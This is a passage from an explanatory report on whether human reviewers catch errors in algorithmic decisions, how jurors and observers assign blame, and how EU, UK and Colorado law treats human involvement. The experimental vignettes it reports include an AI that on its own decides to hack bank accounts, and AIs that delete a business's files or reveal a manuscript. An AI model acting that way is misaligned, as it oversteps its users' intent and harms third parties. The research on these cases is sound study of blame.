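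The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They sent about 45 per cent of cases for investigation both before and after its arrival, but afterwards they chose more high-scoring cases and fewer low-scoring ones. When the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, they needed a supervisor's consent to override it. They still overrode 34 per cent of all such labels and 43 per cent of the wrong ones.

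Reviewers did better when the score was too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. When an investigation should have been mandatory, they investigated about as often whatever score the tool displayed, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

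Later decisions suggest that the call workers had found real signs of risk rather than disagreeing with the tool at random. When a call worker sends a case for investigation, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a child welfare case. In that same band of scores, social workers opened cases for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but only 15 per cent of the others.

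They had several advantages that the caseworker in the benefits office may lack. They heard what the caller reported, which the score did not include. They could open the county's records, which held hundreds of items, and see the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. They also had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The county intended the score to be one consideration among several, so disagreeing with it was an ordinary part of the job.

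De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary these conditions one at a time, because they studied decisions workers had already made. They think access to the records was a key factor, and ask whether workers who started after the tool arrived would do as well. Most of the miscalculated scores were also close to the correct ones. They counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from the one the tool's model would have given with correct data, so the study provides less evidence about errors built into the model, such as treating every late payroll record as a sign of fraud.

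De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern of success when a score was too high, except among the cases with the highest scores. This should concern the benefits office, because a false fraud flag is the same kind of error. Workers still investigated 57 per cent of the cases wrongly labelled as mandatory, though some of those families probably needed a visit anyway. The study shows that reviewers can catch errors under good conditions, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so when an innocent person gets a high score.

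### Override rates in Spain and Poland

Outside experiments, the override rate is often the only figure recorded. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against women who have reported a violent partner or former partner. A woman's score determines her protection, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers could in theory raise a score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic one in 95 per cent of cases.

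Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit based on reverse engineering, gives the same figure and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The figure alone can't support that conclusion. The 5 per cent of cases in which officers changed the score could be exactly those that VioGén scored too low, or a random selection, as the table of 1,000 cases shows.

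A low override rate limits how much good a review can do, because officers who change 5 per cent of the scores can correct at most 5 per cent of them. If VioGén underestimated the risk to one woman in ten, at least half of those women kept a score that was too low. Finding out whether that happened would require measuring how often the score was wrong.

Even records of later violence would not fully show whether officers catch the system's errors. If an officer raises a woman's score and the police then protect her, her attacker may stay away, and the override would look unnecessary even though it may have prevented an attack. A better test would be to have independent experts assess a random sample of cases without seeing the score or the officer's decision.

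Poland's job centres provide stronger evidence, because the reasons for the low rate are also recorded. A computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, it put 2 per cent in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. The system relied on answers from fixed lists, such as the 22 possible answers to a question about the main obstacle to returning to work.

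Polish clerks could accept or override the category the computer chose for a person. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. They mostly lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned it. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The clerks therefore corrected at most about 1 per cent of the profiles, and many of the rest probably got no real review. The statistics don't show how many profiles were wrong.

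A third example is RisCanvi, a system used in Catalan prisons to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials disagreed with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time, and a report that only 18 per cent of the inmates it classified as high risk went on to reoffend.

The 3.2 per cent covers inmates at every level of risk, and a high-risk label can be reasonable even if most people who receive it don't reoffend, so the figures don't show that officials were accepting a system that is wrong four times out of five. It is harder to defend leaving officials without the 18 per cent figure when they use the system, because they can then easily take "high risk" to mean that an inmate will probably reoffend.

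### What separates success from failure

The biggest reason these results differ is whether reviewers had information independent of the model. The Allegheny call workers could look up the facts that the tool had misread. The participants who predicted maths scores had only the model's inputs, and they made its predictions slightly worse. In the cleaner's case, a call to the employer would provide independent information, but the payroll records that caused the model's error would not.

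But reviewers can have the relevant information and still miss errors. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and still gave many wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion. A mammogram needs interpretation, which a suggested rating can influence. A missing entry in a family's history is simpler to recognise once someone opens the record. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where people can in principle establish the truth, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions about the future. That would help explain why radiologists deferred too much and loan officers too little, though the two groups differed in many other ways.

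When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer's mistaken overrides can outnumber the errors they catch. If a system is never wrong, an override can only do harm, which is why participants in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues did best when they had no other action to choose. Frequent errors do not necessarily put people on their guard. The suggestions to radiologists were wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, and few physicians remarked on the failing heart-sound AI. People seem to need feedback on which outputs were wrong, and many reviewers never get it.

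The evidence on time is suggestive but weaker, because none of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to increase reliance on decision aids. Polish clerks blamed a lack of time. A text about the VioGén audit in the AI Incident Database reports that officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked, though the audit's sample was not representative. No experiment is needed to show that the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim is too short to read a medical file.

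Whether reviewers judge a case before or after seeing the system's assessment has a less certain effect. Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and assess each defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI gave correct assessments in the first two cases and a wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66.2 per cent of those who gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment were correct, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first.

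Most of that advantage disappeared once people who had judged first saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43.2 per cent of them were correct, against 34.2 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 150 people in the two groups, only 25 adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 67 chose "medium", neither following the AI nor trusting the witnesses.

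Seeing the AI's assessment first also helped in the two cases where the AI was right. Of those who saw it first, 63.2 per cent judged both cases correctly, against 35.1 per cent of those who judged alone. In other experiments that Agudo and colleagues cite, on pretrial risk and on the carbohydrates in meals, people did better when they judged first. Together with the heart-sound study, these results make judging first worth trying but not something to rely on. An office that tries it should record the caseworker's first judgment and have someone review the cases where she changed her mind, since people in Agudo and colleagues' experiment lost the advantage of judging first when they changed theirs.

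### What the deployer controls

The benefits office controls most of these conditions, and the caseworker controls almost none. The office sets her quota, the threshold and, within the law, what she may look up. It can also require the developer to hide the score until she has written down her own view. The developer has more influence over how often the model errs, but the office can stop using a model that errs too often. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly writes that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because of poor implementation or a lack of control over the system.

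The office is also the only party that can easily measure whether the review works. Neely suggests that organisations put known errors into reviewers' work and count how many the reviewers catch. The benefits office could mix 200 invented claims into the queue over several months, 100 wrongly flagged and 100 correctly flagged. Because the claims would be invented, no real claimant would lose money. They would have to be rare enough that caseworkers didn't become unusually alert.

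Suppose the caseworkers rejected 40 of the false flags and 10 of the correct ones. They would be four times as likely to reject a false flag as a correct one. Their rejections would reduce the total number of errors only if more than a fifth of the real flags were false. A caseworker cannot work out that share from her own files. The office can estimate it by fully investigating a random sample of flags, including those caseworkers have already confirmed.

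## Whom observers and jurors blame

An audit with planted errors can measure how many false flags the benefits office's caseworkers catch, but outsiders usually hear about a single error they missed. If the cleaner's story reaches a newspaper or a jury, readers or jurors have to decide whom to blame from an account of that one case. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over, is partly a prediction about whom they will blame. Experimenters have studied similar questions with vignettes, short invented cases that differ in one or two details between groups of readers.

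### A radiologist who disagrees with the software

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 judged a missed brain bleed and 682 a missed cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and two of those versions also gave an error rate for the AI. The table shows the share of participants who said the radiologist had failed in her duty of care.

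| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version of the case. When an AI had found it, the share of participants who sided against her was higher than when no AI was used, by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, the share was about the same as without AI. An AI that makes the same mistake doesn't seem to reduce the reviewer's blame unless jurors know how accurate it is.

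Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the bleed case. Once jurors knew that half of the AI's flags were false, they were no harsher on a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag than on one who had worked alone. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathise more with a doctor who contradicts it when they learn that it makes mistakes. This explains the effect of the 50 per cent figure well, but it explains the effect of the other figure less well, because software that is wrong about only 1 per cent of the scans it clears sounds nearly perfect. Jurors may have reasoned instead that the bleed must have been hard to see if such good software missed it.

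In a real lawsuit, somebody has to produce these figures, and the hospital or the developer is better placed to do so than the radiologist. If the hospital never checked how often its tool raises false alarms, she may lose a defence because of that omission.

People also judge doctors by whether they followed an AI's advice about treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either followed the recommendation or given the other dose. On a seven-point scale, 1,202 American adults rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the doctor had followed the AI, at 5.45 versus 5.03 for the standard dose and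 5.16 versus 4.74 for the non-standard one.

The study also included 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor who rejected a recommendation for standard care lower than one who accepted it.

This advantage may be shrinking. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported an advantage of about 1.2 points from the AI's support in the original version of the experiment, run in March 2020. The two studies recruited people through different survey services, so differences between the samples may explain some of the drop.

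In these experiments, agreeing with the AI either made no difference to how people judged the doctor or improved their opinion of her. They judged her most harshly when she had overridden the AI and it turned out to be right. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the crumple zone, in which a reviewer who goes along with a machine takes the blame for its errors.

### How the hospital's workflow changes the verdict

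Bernstein's team then used the bleed case to test whether it matters when the radiologist looks at the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In one version, she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Each time she concluded that there was no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

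The preprint of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of the 142 participants (74.7 per cent) who were told the radiologist read the scan once found that she had breached her duty of care. Of the 140 who were told she read it twice, 74 (52.9 per cent) did. The lower figure is close to the 56.3 per cent who had sided against a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Reading the scan before seeing the software's result may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with it, although this comparison is between separate groups of people.

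The radiologist who read the scan twice had both looked at it more often and formed her own opinion before the AI could influence her, and the experiment can't show which of these impressed the jurors. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, points out that the experiment also didn't test whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

A radiologist usually has little say in whether the AI's result appears before or after her first reading, or whether she has time for a second, because the hospital sets the workflow and staffing. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the study, told Penn State that such findings could help a hospital decide "whether to direct your doctors to follow a certain workflow". A hospital that saves time with single readings may therefore be increasing its radiologists' legal risk. The researchers asked participants only about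 the radiologist, so they could not blame the hospital for that choice.

A hospital could improve its radiologists' chances with a jury by having them read each scan before and after seeing the AI's answer, but it might still miss as many bleeds as before. In the experiments on judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, the effect on accuracy was mixed.

Fear of blame can also affect decisions in cases that never reach a court. Grayson Baird, another co-author, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, it will be used against them. Patients then have unnecessary scans and tests. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey in which 21 of 65 radiologists who used a tool for detecting brain bleeds said they were concerned about their legal position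 when they overrode it. The survey did not measure whether this concern changed their reports.

### Adding the developer to the story

The medical experiments gave participants only one person to judge. Carro and Lagnado tested what happens when there is another responsible party in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026). They asked British and American adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused a harm and how much blame it deserved. In the basic story, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts.

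When the story contained only Henry and the AI, participants gave Henry an average blame rating of 49.7 and the AI 73.7. In another version, Henry told the AI to hack the bank, and the ratings were about 87 for Henry and 47 for the AI. In both versions, participants blamed whichever party had chosen the harmful method more.

Carro and Lagnado then gave a new group the basic story, but added a developer that had not properly tested the AI's security before releasing it. The ratings for Henry were lower than in the version without the developer, but those for the AI did not change significantly.

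| | Cause, no developer | Cause, with developer | Blame, no developer | Blame, with developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 50.9 | 38.1 | 49.7 | 36.4 |
| The AI | 79.5 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 68.5 |
| The developer | – | 81.8 | – | 82.2 |

Henry also behaved worse in the new version. He went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer said it expected users to watch the AI continuously. That should have raised his blame rating, so the fall in that rating is more surprising.

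But the result is weaker than it first appears, because the fall in Henry's blame rating was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The AI's rating also fell by about five points, and the analysis did not find that the developer's presence affected the two differently. When Henry had ordered the hacking himself, adding a developer that knew about the danger did not lower his blame rating.

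The developer's wrongdoing may not be necessary for the effect. In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame rating was 28.2, lower than in the version with the developer, even though the story added no other person or company. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so participants could have rated everyone highly, but they still seem to have blamed Henry less when the story listed more causes.

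If these results carry over to offices, how much people blame the caseworker will depend partly on who else they hear about. The cleaner's file names only the caseworker. A newspaper reader who also learned that a manager had set the threshold and the quota would probably blame the caseworker less, even though her own conduct was the same. Unlike the reader, the office knows who made those choices. If it responds to the complaint by saying only that a member of staff confirmed the flag, it gives the public the account most likely to get her blamed.

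In another of Carro and Lagnado's stories, the AI instructs Henry to break into the bank accounts and he does it, which puts him closer to the final reviewer's position. Participants gave him a blame rating of 87, the same as when he gave the order, so they did not treat the AI's instruction as an excuse. They gave the AI 57. People might judge the caseworker more gently, because the flag she confirmed looked correct, whereas breaking into bank accounts is obviously wrong.

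### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Many people want to blame the AI itself, but a court can't make it pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where people shift its share of the fault. They gave each of 199 American participants two of four invented cases. In one, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI, which later reveals it. In another, an AI deletes a business's files. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company offering it and the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

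Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Of the 389 individual answers, 97 included some blame for the AI. Such answers were much more common in the manuscript and deletion cases, where the company's conduct had contributed to the harm, than in the two cases where it had not.

Three participants gave the same first answer in the manuscript case but divided the AI's 15 per cent differently, which shows why the estimate of the shift varies so much.

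| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, and C clearly shifted blame to the victim and the user. Whether B shifted any blame to them depends on how much the company should have received.

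One possible standard treats the AI like an employee, whose employer is legally responsible for all of the employee's fault. The company's share should then rise by 15 points to 55, but B moved eight of those points to the user and the victim. By this standard, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) shifted fault to the user or the victim.

The other standard removes the AI and keeps everyone else in the same proportions. If the AI had a share of *a* per cent, a party with *s* per cent should now have

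*s* × 100 / (100 − *a*)

With *a* = 15, the victim's 10 per cent becomes about 12, the company's 40 becomes 47 and the user's 35 becomes 41. These match B's figures, so B shifted no fault. By this standard, only 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent) shifted fault to the user or the victim. The researchers left out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because they left no other shares to scale up.

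The higher figure matters to someone who thinks companies should answer for everything their AI does. The lower one is a better test of the crumple zone, because people who keep the same proportions haven't singled anyone out for more blame. Both figures cover only answers in which people initially blamed the AI. As shares of all 389 answers, they are about 18 and 7 per cent.

Even some of that 7 per cent may reflect people who would have changed their answers anyway. Every participant learned that the AI could not be at fault, and without a comparison group, there is no way to tell how many.

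Blame shifted from the AI to the person harmed almost as often as to the user. By the lower estimate, 26 answers shifted fault: 13 raised only the user's share, 10 raised only the victim's, and three raised both. The crumple zone metaphor doesn't predict this shift to the victim. In the benefits case, a juror who reasoned this way might blame the cleaner for not making sure her employer filed on time.

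These changes can cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose the harm is $100,000, each party pays only its own share, and the user is broke. The victim would recover $55,000 from the company under A's division, $47,000 under B's and only $30,000 under C's. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for careless companies and users, which would let the victim collect from either of them everything except the victim's own share. Percentages also matter under rules such as Colorado's, which divides fault between developers and deployers.

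### Drivers, cars and a Florida jury

Earlier research on cars fits Elish's prediction better. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), studied a person and a machine that share the driving. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people blamed the machine less when both had made a mistake, which would leave the human as the more obvious one to blame. But this finding doesn't hold for automated driving in general. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations tested.

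A real jury faced a similar question in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, through Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

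In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. This leaves 67 per cent for McGee, if the jurors blamed nobody else. The award against Tesla was about $243 million, with $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The driver therefore seems to have received most of the fault. He had taken his eyes off the road, but the jurors did not think his negligence excused the manufacturer. Electrek, a news site that welcomed the verdict, stresses that the jurors saw internal Tesla evidence and could compare the marketing of Autopilot with what the system did. Carro and Lagnado's participants similarly gave the developer a high blame rating once they knew what it had failed to do.

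The outcome differs from the Uber case in Tempe, perhaps mostly because of who was charged or sued. Prosecutors in Tempe charged only the driver, so no criminal jury could divide the blame between her and Uber. The Florida plaintiffs sued the manufacturer and had good reason to look for evidence against it. Jurors may also hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, as they did in research by Hans that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

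Tesla may still get the verdict overturned. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, and the company appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a group supporting Tesla argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not any defect in the car, caused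 the crash. If the court fully accepts this argument, only the driver will remain at fault.

### The crumple zone as a prediction

Elish claims that people blame the nearest human more than that person's control over the system justifies, and that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

The second claim fits the evidence poorly when people can see that those organisations were involved. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer more than the user or the AI when the AI had chosen the harmful method, and the Florida jury made Tesla pay even though the driver had been looking for his phone. The claim is more plausible when nobody mentions the organisation, as in the radiology experiments, but those experiments can't confirm it because participants had no opportunity to blame the hospital.

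The first claim remains largely untested. A radiologist who misses a bleed has made a mistake, so the jurors who held her responsible, half of the total, didn't necessarily blame her too much. To show excessive blame, researchers would have to vary how much control the person being judged had. They could tell half of the participants that a caseworker had three minutes for each file and needed a supervisor's consent to reject a flag, and tell the other half that she had 40 minutes and could decide freely. If both groups blamed her equally, the result would strongly support Elish. None of these experiments made that comparison. The drone overseers in the experiment by Faas and colleagues felt less responsible when they had only one option, but outside observers may not blame them any less.

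We may also learn little from vignettes about the first news reports after an accident, which is when Elish expects most crumple zones to form. Reporters may know little more than the operator's name at that point, while vignette readers get a complete and reliable account from the start. They know, for instance, that the AI's flag was correct.

Vignettes are closer to a trial, but they also leave out much of what happens in one. Tobia and colleagues note that real jurors would hear opposing experts, and that only a fraction of malpractice lawsuits reach a jury. The participants also didn't deliberate together, and their verdicts had no financial consequences. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what changes people's judgments than of how often a real radiologist would lose a lawsuit.

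The experiments suggest that wrongly clearing a claimant is more dangerous for the caseworker than wrongly confirming a flag. If she clears a claimant who turns out to be a fraudster, the file shows that she overrode a correct flag, whereas if she wrongly confirms the flag on the cleaner, she can at least say that she agreed with the model. A caseworker who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to confirm doubtful flags, which harms honest claimants.

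## What the law counts as a human decision and who is liable

The cleaner needs a law that lets her challenge the decision or recover her lost income. The caseworker's sign-off raises two legal questions that are easy to confuse: whether it makes the result a human decision, so that the special rules on automated decisions don't apply, and who is liable if the decision is wrong. A court could accept that the caseworker made the decision and still order the office to pay, because employers are usually liable for what their staff do at work. If the court found that the model made the decision, it would still have to work out who owes the cleaner money.

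### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping someone's income support clearly does. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, safeguards should let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The organisation must also tell the person that the decision is automated and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

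The benefits office avoids these requirements if the caseworker's confirmation counts as real human involvement. It must still follow the GDPR's general rules, such as keeping personal data accurate, but the cleaner loses the rights that come with Article 22. Wagner and Green criticise this loophole.

In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that a review has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK law by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, also uses the phrase "token gesture" and adds that the review should be timely.

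A caseworker who confirms flags without opening the files would probably fail this standard. The answer is less clear if she reads each file for three minutes but the data rules keep her from seeing the bank statements. The guidelines set no minimum review time or override rate, so two regulators could inspect the same office and disagree.

Regulators have an easier case when nobody reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 of the GDPR and its information rules, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that 171 French drivers had complained. According to the regulator, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement when it flagged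 suspected fraud or when their customer ratings fell below a threshold.

Uber will appeal. It told reporters that it stopped the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations for low ratings in 2022, and that its policies now include human reviews, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to *Ολλανδία*, from the Greek news site Newsbeast.

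The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive, but not how much human review would have been enough. If an Uber employee had clicked "confirm" on each deactivation, the regulator would have had to decide whether the clicks were a token gesture. Article 22 restricts letting software end someone's work because a rating fell below a threshold, but it doesn't govern where the company sets that threshold.

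### When the score itself is the decision

The 2018 guidelines on token reviews concern the person at the end of the process. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered an earlier step, the production of a score. Lawyers usually call this the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the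 score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU read Article 22 as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The effects were significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

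The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ. The bank might have to explain, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, so OQ couldn't get the explanation she had a right to.

After this judgment, a decision can count as automated even if a person later signs it. Suppose a separate company scores claims for the benefits office, and the office stops payment on nearly every claim the company flags. On the Court's reasoning, the company makes an automated decision about the cleaner when it produces her score, even if the caseworker later approves the flag. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the scoring agency and not just on the lender. The Court also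 treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, so the scoring company would need one of the three exceptions, which don't include a caseworker's approval.

The judgment leaves open how strongly the office must rely on the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU took the finding about banks from the Wiesbaden court. Another court would need its own evidence, and the share of flags that reviewers confirm, the obvious figure to use, can mislead. In the invented office with 10,000 claims, caseworkers who override a fifth of the wrong flags confirm 86 per cent of all flags at the low threshold and 92 per cent at the high one. The rate rises because a larger share of the flags is right, not because the caseworkers defer more. A court that relied on this figure alone would treat the office as more automated at the high threshold, even though it harms fewer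 honest people there.

It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies to an organisation that runs its own model. The CJEU described the gap in protection as a risk when three parties are involved. A benefits office that built its own model could explain the score itself, so the gap would not arise. The broad reading of "decision" might still cover the office's score, but the office could argue that its scoring and its caseworker's review are parts of one decision.

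Even if Article 22 applies, national law can authorise the fraud model, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which it may do so. But the law must include safeguards. According to the CJEU, these must require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccuracies in the data, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination, and must allow people to get a human to intervene. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law was good enough, because it regulated only the use of scores and not how agencies produce them.

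The cleaner may be better off if the law classifies her case as automated, because these safeguards could help her more than the caseworker's signature did. The office would have to correct inaccuracies and minimise errors, which means doing something about late payroll records. If it successfully claims that a human made the decision, the special safeguards don't apply.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts the word "meaningful" in the statute, whereas in the EU it comes from guidelines. Anyone applying the UK test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament put the same definition into the rules for the police and other law enforcement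 bodies, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

Parliament also made it easier for organisations to take solely automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, a more permissive system based on safeguards replaced a general ban with narrow exceptions on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Much stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

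Under the EU rule, an office that cannot use one of the exceptions needs a human in the process to make the decision lawful. A British office using ordinary financial data can usually automate the decision openly if it provides the safeguards, so it has less reason to hire a token reviewer. It still has some reason to claim that a caseworker was meaningfully involved, because then it would not have to provide those safeguards.

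The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its draft reading of the test on 31 March 2026 in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a reviewer must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A caseworker who can only help the cleaner appeal after her payments stop would not meet this requirement.

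The draft also says that designing or building a system isn't enough for meaningful human involvement, because that work happens before there are any real cases to decide. The ICO needs some rule like this, since people design every system and an organisation could otherwise call any automated decision human. But the rule also means that the designers, who have the most influence, don't count towards the test. An office can therefore set a threshold carelessly and still pass because its caseworker is well trained.

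Organisations don't yet apply the idea consistently, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026). The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May, and the ICO planned to publish the final version later in 2026. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. The code will probably not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

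### A Colorado law that doesn't depend on the signature

A human reviewer makes less difference under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027 to important decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. It covers a system whose output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law still applies after a caseworker's approval if the model's score helped to produce the result.

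After an adverse decision, the person affected may ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, the training to review it, and enough information to understand the main factors in the system's output and its limitations. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. This is one of the most exact definitions of a real review in any statute, although a deployer can refuse a review by arguing that it is not commercially reasonable.

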